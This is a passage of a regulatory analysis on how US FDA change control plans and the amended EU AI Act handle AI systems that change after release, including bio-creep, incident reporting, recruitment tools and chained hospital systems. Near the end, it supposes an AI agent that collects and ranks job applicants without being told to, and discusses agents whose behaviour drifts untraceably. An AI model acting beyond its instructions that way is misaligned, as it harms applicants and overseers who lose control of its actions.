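The margin in this example protects patients partly because the maker measures it from the original device. Suppose instead that the maker compares each version only with the one before, and that each may be up to two percentage points worse. A device that starts with a sensitivity of 90% could fall to 80% after five updates, even though every version met the rule. Researchers who study drug trials call this gradual decline bio-creep.

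A good statistical test makes the full loss unlikely, because a version that is exactly two points worse should rarely pass. But if the test set is large enough, a version that is 1.5 points worse will usually pass, and five such versions in a row would lose 7.5 points. With a small test set, the maker cannot reliably tell such versions apart. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 78% from one of 80% takes about 3,200 true cases, by the calculation used for the sepsis model.

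Feng and colleagues simulated several rules for approving updates. A new version had to be better in either sensitivity or specificity, and no more than five points worse in the other. They proposed versions that lost 2.5 points in one measure and gained 1.25 in the other, alternating between the two. Each version looks like a reasonable trade-off, but every pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points. If a regulator approved ten in a row, the device would lose 6.25 points in each. When the researchers compared each version only with the last approved one, this decline occurred consistently.

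Comparing new versions with the original device limits the decline, but it doesn't protect later improvements. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The rule that compared them only with the original performed worst, much like approving everything. Once the device had improved, the original was too easy to match, so the rule allowed the device to lose its gains.

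The FDA's recommendation to compare each version with both the original and the latest version prevents a sudden loss of these gains, but not a slow one. Suppose that the original device had a sensitivity of 80%, that updates have raised it to 90%, and that the margin is two points. Ignoring errors in measurement, the lowest sensitivity that later versions could reach depends on the comparison:

| Each new version is compared with | Lowest permitted sensitivity |
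|---|---|
| The latest version only | No limit |
| The original only | 78%, possibly in one update |
| The original and the latest version | 78%, after six updates |
| Every earlier version | 88% |

Feng and colleagues' preferred remedy is to compare each new version with every earlier one. The FDA comes close to this in an appendix, where it asks how the maker will show that a new version performs at least as well as "previously validated versions, including the original version".

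A maker that proposes many updates will get some bad ones approved by chance. Feng and colleagues therefore give it a limited budget for errors. Each test uses up part of the budget, and the maker gets that part back after a set period. In the simulations, the budget allowed an average of no more than 0.2 bad approvals over a window of 15 rounds. A more generous scheme enlarges the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark. Approvals alone do not enlarge it, because a maker could collect them by switching back and forth between two equivalent versions. Both schemes controlled the decline and still approved most of the useful updates.

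These guarantees assume that the patients and the data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings (2020)* restates this limitation and looks for approval rules that work when conditions change. If patients change so much that the ranking of the versions keeps changing, an update that looks bad one month may be the best one the next. The guarantees are therefore weakest when conditions change, which is when makers most need to update.

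Section 515C also limits how much devices can worsen from one product to the next. A company seeking clearance by comparison with a predicate that has a plan must use the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than a predicate that had already worsened. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it separately.

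The maker of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease, used a plan to update the device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The maker kept each patient's data in only one of the sets used for training, tuning and testing. It also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients. Fixed targets prevent performance from falling below a set level over repeated updates, but if the original device comfortably exceeded its targets, later versions can still get worse until they only just meet them.

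### Plans, incident reports and recalls

Most AI devices have no plan. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 (17%) of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had a plan, 15 of them in radiology. That share may have grown since, because the FDA did not finish its guidance until December 2024.

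The same study found that only 26 of the 168 public summaries included the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. Without these figures, a hospital has no baseline and cannot tell whether an update has made the device worse for a particular group.

Once a device is in use, the FDA relies heavily on MAUDE, a database of reports of harm and malfunction. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023 had adverse-event reports and 5.8% had been recalled, both lower than the rates for other cleared devices.

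These low rates could mean that AI devices are safer, or that people do not notice or report their failures. A nurse can see a cracked catheter and report it. If a model that used to miss 20 of every 100 cancers now misses 30, no single missed cancer reveals the change, because the model always missed some. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also questions whether a system built for devices in general captures the problems specific to AI. The reporting codes are also broad. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted the reports into 27 main categories of device problem, one of which covers all software faults, in AI or ordinary programs.

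*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 AI devices had been recalled, at a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. The study of recalls and clinical evidence also linked missing information on clinical performance to a higher risk of recall. The early timing and the link to missing information suggest that many recalls concern faults that better testing could have found before release. These findings reveal little about slow deterioration, which may not lead to a recall unless somebody is measuring performance.

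### What the FDA can require and what it only recommends

Section 515C lets the FDA require that a plan include labelling for safe use as the device changes, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device does not function as intended. It does not mention monitoring. A maker can report only the problems it knows about, so the duty to notify is of limited use if nobody checks the device's results. Other sections of the U.S. Code give the FDA authority over surveillance of devices after they reach the market.

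The guidance covers monitoring but is not binding. The draft recommended "real-world monitoring", while the final version recommends plans for post-market surveillance, which "may include" it. Baumhardt reads this as a move towards a more formal system, but the new wording also makes it easier for a maker to leave out measurements of performance in use. In the appendix, the FDA asks whether the maker has a plan to monitor real-world performance and, if not, why none is needed. It also asks how the maker will track wrong diagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events, the kind of evidence that MAUDE mostly lacks.

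In 2025 the FDA extended this approach to AI devices in general. *From Bench to Bedside* describes that year's draft guidance, which covers monitoring plans to detect data drift and respond to safety problems. The draft guidance also consists of recommendations.

On 2 February 2026, the FDA's binding rules for manufacturers' quality systems incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Baumhardt explains that the standard requires manufacturers to gather information about their devices from various sources, look for trends and use the results to improve the design. This general monitoring duty applies to bandages as well as AI. It does not set a minimum sensitivity, an interval between checks or a number of cases to check.

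The FDA can obtain more specific commitments through the plan itself. If a maker promises in its plan to measure sensitivity every quarter and to restore the old version when sensitivity falls below 85%, it must do so or risk enforcement. For De Novo devices, the FDA can also write requirements for the plan into the special controls, the binding conditions it sets for a new type of device. But a company that doesn't intend to change its model has no reason to submit a plan, even though new scanners or different patients can make an unchanged model perform worse.

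## The EU duty to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents

The EU AI Act requires the provider of every high-risk system to monitor it throughout its lifetime and to report serious incidents to a national regulator. Unlike the US system of change control plans, the monitoring duty applies whether or not the provider intends to update its product. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes marked in the text of the Act.

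### Which systems are high-risk

Annex I of the Act lists product safety laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. Under Article 6, an AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

A system can also be high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III lists uses such as grading exams, filtering job applications, scoring credit, ranking emergency calls and assessing evidence in criminal cases, grouped into eight areas. The number of users doesn't affect this classification, so a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because 500 million people use it.

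A provider may decide that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Providers cannot use this exception for systems that profile people. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, reports that since the Omnibus, the public entry no longer has to include those reasons or the countries where the system is on sale. This will make it harder for outsiders to spot a provider that has wrongly exempted itself from monitoring.

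The Act leaves some products almost entirely to other laws. Its duties to monitor and to report incidents do not cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a car, an aircraft, a train or, since the Omnibus, a machine.

### From the log to the repair

Suppose an ambulance service uses AI software to rank emergency calls by urgency, and an update makes the software rank strokes too low when the caller has a strong foreign accent. Exposing this fault would require applying several articles of the Act together.

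Article 12 requires the software to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the software. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of the emergency software largely decides what to record. If it leaves out the version number, investigators will struggle to connect the missed strokes with the update.

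Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is long enough to check predictions about strokes, which a hospital can confirm within days, but not to check a credit score if the borrower defaults after two years. By then, a company that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have the prediction on record. A regulator could argue that credit scoring calls for longer storage, but the Act doesn't specify a longer period.

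The ambulance service must also monitor the software itself. Article 26 requires deployers to base this monitoring on the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, to tell the provider what they find. If the service has reason to believe that the software presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay and stop using the software. What the service monitors therefore depends largely on the instructions. If they tell staff to watch for crashes and slow responses, nobody may think to compare how the software performs for callers with different accents.

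Article 72 places the main monitoring duty on the provider. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance, following a written plan. The data may come from deployers or other sources, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page. In the ambulance example, the provider needs the hospital's diagnoses to learn which callers really had strokes, but neither Article 72 nor Article 26 gives it a clear right to that data.

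If the provider has reason to think its system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the regulator. Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025, could count as a correction.

### What Article 72 leaves open

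Article 72 requires monitoring to be "proportionate to the nature of the AI technologies and the risks" of the system, and to let the provider evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but it sets no metric, threshold or frequency. One provider might compare its software's rankings with hospital diagnoses every month and withdraw any version that catches fewer than 85% of strokes, while another might send its customers a questionnaire once a year. The questionnaire looks weak for software on which lives depend, but a regulator who objected would have to argue that it was not "proportionate".

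Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The provider can then use the declared level as a partial benchmark for the live system. But the provider chooses the metrics, and a single overall figure can hide a serious fault.

Suppose that the software used to catch 90% of strokes but now catches only 60% among callers with strong accents, who account for 5% of stroke calls. Overall sensitivity falls only to 88.5% (0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 60). With the error rates used for the sepsis model, a provider that monitors only overall sensitivity needs about 3,300 confirmed strokes to detect the fall. A provider that measures the affected group separately needs only about 12 strokes in that group, or roughly 240 in all.

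The original Act would have narrowed these choices by requiring the Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. The Commission had proposed dropping the harmonised plan to offer "more flexibility".

There is a case for flexibility, because the same metrics can't suit both exam grading and surgical robots. A binding template could have allowed for this by letting providers choose the metric, threshold and interval while requiring every plan to state them. Guidance can recommend stating them, but a provider may depart from it if its plan satisfies Article 72 in another way.

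### Police data and sensitive personal data

The provider's monitoring duty does not cover the "sensitive operational data" of law-enforcement authorities that use its system. The term refers to data about preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, if disclosing it could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Article 26 makes the same exception when these authorities report to the provider.

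The exemption protects investigations, but it can also keep providers from learning how cases turned out. Providers need those outcomes to test the Annex III tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that a person will reoffend. Disclosing yearly error totals from closed cases would seldom endanger a trial, so the exemption should rarely prevent police from sharing them, though the Act does not expressly require police to do so.

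To monitor a system for discrimination, a company needs to know who belongs to which group, but EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion and other sensitive matters. The new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data exceptionally, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data, record why it needs them, keep other parties from accessing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended, whichever comes first.

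These safeguards fit a single investigation better than continuous monitoring. If a provider corrects a bias and deletes the data, it may have to collect new data to check whether the next update brings the bias back. An ambulance service cannot simply pass on callers' ethnic origin under Article 4a, though it could calculate and share the error rates for each group. The permission for providers also refers to the Act's rules on training, validation and test data, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers data that a provider collects from live use only for monitoring.

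Article 4a gives a similar permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. It states that this wider permission creates no obligation to look for bias. EDRi objects that sensitive data will become a normal part of AI development, with less oversight where a system is not high-risk. It also considers pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) too weak a safeguard because AI tools can re-identify people. The Commission had proposed relaxing part of the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the final law kept the stricter wording. Article 4a has applied since the Omnibus entered into force (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

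### Serious incidents and their deadlines

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the harms listed in the Act. Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator, of the country where it happened. The deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
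|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, if it is a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |
| Any other breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

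A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The deadlines are maximums. A provider must normally report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. It may send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

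If a stroke patient dies because emergency software ranked the call too low, the software has contributed indirectly to the death, since a dispatcher made the final decision. The ambulance service must inform the software's provider immediately, and then the regulator. The provider has at most ten days to report. The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to *Article 73 reporting of serious incidents*.

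All these periods begin when someone becomes aware of the incident, so if monitoring is poor, a report can meet the deadline long after the harm began. If a fault can be found only by comparing groups and the provider does this once a year, the report could arrive 380 days after the harm began (365 + 15). Discrimination across several countries has one of the shortest deadlines, but it may take months of data to detect.

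*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* argues that the threshold for a serious incident is also uncertain. Harm to health or property must be serious, but the definition doesn't set this condition for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Read literally, it could cover a minor breach that affects one person. The definition is narrow for infrastructure, where the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. A power cut that engineers repair within a day may not qualify on that ground, however many homes it affects.

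Gradual deterioration fits the definition of a serious incident poorly because no single missed stroke reveals it. It is also unclear whether a miss within the declared error rate counts as a malfunction. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation addresses this problem by requiring manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents (trend reporting). Article 73 has no equivalent requirement, although the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the early detection of "potentially harmful patterns" as one of its aims.

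For AI medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, because device law already covers deaths and injuries. The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. During the investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is hard to apply to a system that learns continuously, because each new case may change it. The provider would need to save a copy of the system as it was at the time of the incident. Retraining a faulty model immediately might protect the next patient, but without that copy it could also destroy the evidence.

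The Commission was due to issue guidance on these questions by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting form on 26 September 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice invited comments until 7 November. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in summer 2026 that the final version had not appeared. According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the draft covers what counts as a serious incident, how to judge causation and when a provider becomes aware of an incident. Until the Commission adopts the guidance, providers have no final official interpretation of the points that determine their reporting deadlines.

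### When the duties take effect

The Omnibus postponed Articles 12, 19, 20 and 26, along with the other core rules for high-risk systems. They now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the amended Article 113, which sets the dates of application, does not postpone them. They have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* notes that this is a year earlier than under the original Act for most Annex I products.

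This has no practical effect yet, because the Omnibus also postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. In December 2025, the Commission presented slides to member states explaining that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to anyone (Council of the European Union, *Omnibus VII*, 2025). The slides concerned the proposal, but the final law defers Article 6 in the same way. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also gives the later dates for incident reporting. If emergency-call software contributed to a death today, Article 73 would not require a report, though other laws might.

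Many older systems will remain exempt even after these dates. Under Article 111, the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if one unit was lawfully marketed, other units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

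This exemption works badly for drift. If a company released a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and a recession later made its scores unreliable, the Act would not require the company to monitor them as long as the system's design stayed the same. Redesigning the model to fix the problem could bring the system under the full rules, which gives the company some reason not to do it.

The Omnibus may also reduce the duties for some products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where equivalent product laws, such as those on medical devices, can limit the Act's requirements. These limits can apply to the articles on logs and corrective action, among others, but not to Articles 72 and 73.

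### The dispute over the delay

The Commission's main argument for postponement was that companies lacked the tools to comply. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk systems. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research note. National governments were late too. The Future of Privacy Forum found in summer 2026 that only a limited number had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point. Countries without a functioning regulator would have had no authority ready to receive incident reports.

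Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) justifies the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules for Annex III systems would have applied.

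EDRi and its partners reply that the delay leaves people without protection in areas such as policing, employment and public services. They think the EU should have issued guidance and funded regulators properly instead of reopening the law. They also warn that companies now have a reason to release systems before December 2027 to benefit from the exemption. The original Act created a similar incentive, but the Omnibus gives companies 16 more months to act on it.

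Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the opposite direction. She considers the requirements for high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has postponed them without fixing them. If she is right, companies will face the same difficulties in December 2027.

The lack of standards is a weaker argument for delay than it first appears, because standards are voluntary and providers can comply without them, according to the Commission's own slides. The argument is somewhat stronger for requirements such as accuracy and robustness, where a company may need to redesign its product and wants to know what will satisfy a regulator. It is much weaker for incident reporting, because a provider does not need a technical standard to report that its software may have contributed to a death. Once national regulators were ready, the EU could have brought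 Article 6 into force for Article 73 alone and begun to collect reports before the other requirements applied.

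## When a retrained recruitment tool becomes a new system in EU law

Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. If somebody later makes a substantial modification, the Act treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. Providers and deployers therefore have to judge which changes count as substantial. They have no rulings to guide them, because the requirements will not apply to recruitment tools until 2 December 2027.

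*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), works through several invented examples. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the paper's series, and such companies would benefit from a rule that exempts most updates.

In the first example, a retailer (the deployer) buys a tool that screens job applications. The vendor (the provider) has assessed the tool for ranking candidates against a defined profile of skills for entry-level retail jobs.

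### The test in Article 3(23)

The amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose that the provider assessed. Those requirements cover data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among other things.

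It is unclear when a change "affects" compliance. On a strict reading, it does so only if the system stops meeting a requirement, but on a broad reading any shift in accuracy could count, even an improvement. Recital 128, in the Act's non-binding preamble, supports the broad reading because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. The Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules, which uses an older version of the same concept, supports a narrower one. In CERRE's summary of the guide, a change is substantial if it goes beyond the risks the provider first assessed, adds a new danger or makes an existing one worse, and calls for extra safeguards.

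A new assessment is less of an obstacle for a recruitment tool than for many medical devices, because under Article 43(2) the provider does the assessment without an outside body. Under the Blue Guide, the provider can also reuse tests and documents for anything the change did not affect.

### Five changes to the tool

The easiest case is use for internal promotion. The retailer's HR department reconfigures the tool to evaluate current employees, gives it performance reviews and attendance records that the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The vendor did not plan any of these changes. The purpose has also changed, because the Act lists recruitment and promotion decisions as separate high-risk uses. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, and the move from one listed use to another would probably be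 enough by itself.

The answer is less clear if the retailer leaves the software alone but uses it for every job it advertises, from warehouse worker to accountant. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This vendor described entry-level retail jobs, which suggests that the purpose has changed. But a substantial modification under Article 3(23) requires a change to the system, and nobody has altered the software. The retailer may instead be breaking its duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions for use. If so, it is still a deployer, without the provider's duties that a substantial modification would bring.

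Yearly retraining looks more like maintenance. The HR department retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, using the same kind of data for the same purpose. If the vendor planned this in its first assessment, the change is not substantial. Otherwise, it depends on whether retraining has affected the tool's compliance with the Act. Suppose the tool used to identify 80% of suitable men and 80% of suitable women, and now identifies 84% and 76%. If there are equal numbers of suitable men and women, it still identifies 80% overall. The technical documentation must include accuracy for specific groups, so the vendor should be able to detect the gap. But the Act does not specify how large a gap breaches its requirements.

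The retailer can also change who gets an interview without new code or training data, by using the vendor's settings screen to alter the weight of each criterion or lower the score needed for the shortlist. For example, giving more weight to unbroken employment could lower the ranking of applicants who took parental leave. If the vendor assessed the full range of settings, any choice within that range counts as planned. If the vendor tested only the default settings, the retailer could make a substantial modification without realising it.

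Finally, the vendor may replace the general-purpose model the tool is built on. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that use another company's model to extract information from CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. A new model can change what a score means, so a cut-off that selected one applicant in five might now select one in three. In CERRE's example, the replacement significantly affects accuracy. If the vendor did not plan the replacement, it is very likely a substantial modification.

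A vendor that did plan to replace the model could not have tested a model that did not yet exist. It could have planned a procedure, such as running each new model on the same set of applications and rejecting any whose accuracy for any group falls below a stated level. It is uncertain whether such a procedure would make the replacement "foreseen or planned". The vendor may also struggle to carry it out. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff, found that secrecy about third-party models makes it hard to obtain the technical information needed to show compliance. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the necessary information and access, but it does not expressly require advance notice of a new model.

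Even a trial of the new model could raise the question, since CERRE notes that an A/B test within a product already on the market might count as research or as use of a modified system. Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions, but they need a testing plan, registration and the participants' informed consent.

### Planned changes and feedback loops

Article 43(4) has a special rule for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the documentation to describe in detail the changes and the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

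The vendor of the recruitment tool might state that it will retrain the model each January on the past year's applications, test it on a separate set, and release it only if accuracy for each group stays within two percentage points of its original level. In the retrained version above, accuracy for each group moved by four points, so that version would fall outside this plan.

It is debatable whether a model that the vendor retrains once a year "continues to learn". Ferrario and Hatherley treat periodic retraining as covered, while CERRE's example is learning from user interactions or feedback during operation. The vendor can also rely on the definition in Article 3(23), which excludes every change that the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns.

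Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Article 43(4) uses the same phrase, "continue to learn", so a vendor that claims the exemption for its yearly retraining can hardly deny that it must control these feedback loops.

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 200 in each group are suitable. The tool shortlists 160 of the suitable men and 120 of the suitable women, and nobody else. If the vendor then labels everyone on the shortlist as suitable and everyone else as unsuitable, 16% of men and 12% of women will be labelled suitable in the new training data, although the true figure is 20% for both. The next version will be trained to repeat the first version's mistakes. One remedy is for recruiters to review a random sample of rejected applications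 and correct the labels of suitable people the tool missed.

### The incentive to plan broadly

CERRE observes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A vendor may prefer to plan for a wide range of changes but state a narrow purpose for the tool. If it writes that it may retrain the model on any applicant data and replace any component, it could later argue that it had planned every update. If it offers the tool only for entry-level retail jobs, it doesn't have to show that the tool works for all jobs, and a customer that wants to use it for other jobs may have to carry out the new assessment.

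Annex IV limits vague plans by requiring detail and signed, dated test reports that cover the planned changes. A vendor can't produce a meaningful test report for "any component". Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, providers would also have to describe a "clear and unambiguous" intended purpose, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

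The main weakness is that nobody outside the company has to read the plan before release, whereas the FDA reviews change control plans for medical devices in advance. A regulator can ask for the documentation for ten years after release, but by the time it asks, the tool may have rejected many applicants under a plan that was too vague. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to require assessment by an outside body for recruitment tools without a new law. In deciding whether to do so, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough qualified bodies.

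### Who becomes the provider

A vendor that substantially modifies the tool remains its provider and must repeat the conformity assessment. If the retailer makes the modification, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider of the modified tool in place of the vendor. A retailer that added video analysis would therefore need a quality management system, technical documentation, a monitoring plan and a conformity assessment for a model it did not build. A company can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system.

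The amended Article 25 requires the original vendor to help, where relevant, by supplying sufficient technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that others must not change its system into a high-risk one. This exception can apply to a general chatbot but not to a recruitment tool, which is high-risk from the start.

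CERRE finds that the retailer has no direct duty to tell the vendor about a modification. The vendor might keep collecting data from a tool for which it is no longer legally responsible, without knowing why the results have changed. The retailer might not realise that it has become a provider.

### Tools released before December 2027

Article 111 exempts a recruitment tool already on the market on 2 December 2027 until its design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore replace the underlying model in November 2027 and keep the exemption.

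Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This is hard to apply to older tools, because the definition of a substantial modification depends on what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment, and the Act did not require one when those tools came onto the market. Regulators will therefore have to judge the change without an initial assessment to compare it against.

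Adding video analysis would clearly alter the design. Retraining on the same kind of data arguably leaves it unchanged, so a vendor might retrain an exempt tool every year without coming under the rules. Replacing the underlying model is more likely to count as a significant change, since that model performs most of the tool's functions. It is unclear whether using the tool for promotion decisions would count, because Recital 177 mentions changes in purpose but Article 111 itself refers only to design.

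### A planned update that harms another system

CERRE's second example is a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of an operation. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward after surgery. It sets tighter alert thresholds for patients System A rates as high-risk, and looser ones for low-risk patients to reduce false alarms. System D uses System C's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

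The vendor of System A recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan from the initial assessment, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of Systems B and C validated their products with the old ratings.

Suppose the update correctly moves 100 elderly patients from the high-risk class to the low-risk class, and ten of them will deteriorate after surgery. If System C detects 90% of such cases with its tight thresholds and 70% with its loose ones, it will now miss three of these patients instead of one. System C now protects these patients less well, even though System A has improved and nobody has changed System C.

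Article 3(23) covers changes to a system, but in System C only the inputs have changed. On the usual reading, neither vendor needs a new assessment. The monitoring required by Article 72 may eventually reveal the problem, but only after System C has missed patients. CERRE points out that the Act barely addresses how companies should notify one another about modifications. The hospital could prevent the harm by running System C silently on the new ratings before accepting the update, but it would need advance notice and a way to test the two systems together.

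### General-purpose systems and agents

The test in Article 3(23) compares a changed system with the one the provider assessed. Providers usually release general-purpose chatbots without assessing them for high-risk uses, so there is no assessed version to compare against. For these systems, the test in Article 25 is instead whether someone has modified the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The separate rules on modifying general-purpose models apply to the model underlying the chatbot.

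A company clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it builds a recruitment tool that sends CVs to a chatbot and returns a ranked shortlist. This is less clear if the company gives all its employees a chatbot and some HR staff use it to summarise CVs or compare applicants' skills. CERRE gives a similar example of a university whose teachers use a chatbot to write exam questions and sample answers, then grade the students' work themselves.

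CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems. With a high threshold, though, applicants could miss out on jobs because of a chatbot's comparison that nobody had tested for bias. The output's influence on the decision seems a better guide than the name of the task, because a summary that leaves out an applicant's main qualification can hurt their chances as much as a low score.

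AI agents make it harder to identify a system's purpose. An agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human involvement, often by using other software. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act does not define an agent, though an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the ordinary rules. Suppose a manager tells a general-purpose agent to fill a vacancy by Friday, and the agent collects and ranks CVs without being told to. Neither the agent's provider nor the manager chose a recruitment tool. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from an agent's own behaviour.

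An agent can also change between updates, for example by storing memories of earlier tasks. If it remembers which applicants a recruiter liked, it may rank the next group differently. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This follows fairly directly from the rules on planned changes, because a provider that cannot trace a change cannot show that it stayed within the plan. A provider might still be able to use an agent with memory by saving each state of the memory as a version, or by clearing it after each vacancy. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

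### Identity over time

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the rules on substantial modification depend on what makes an AI system the same system after it changes. He builds on the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, who define an artefact by its function and the context in which people design and use it, and allow its materials to change. In Ferrario's version, an AI system remains the same if it keeps its function, its requirements for working properly and its level of success in meeting them.

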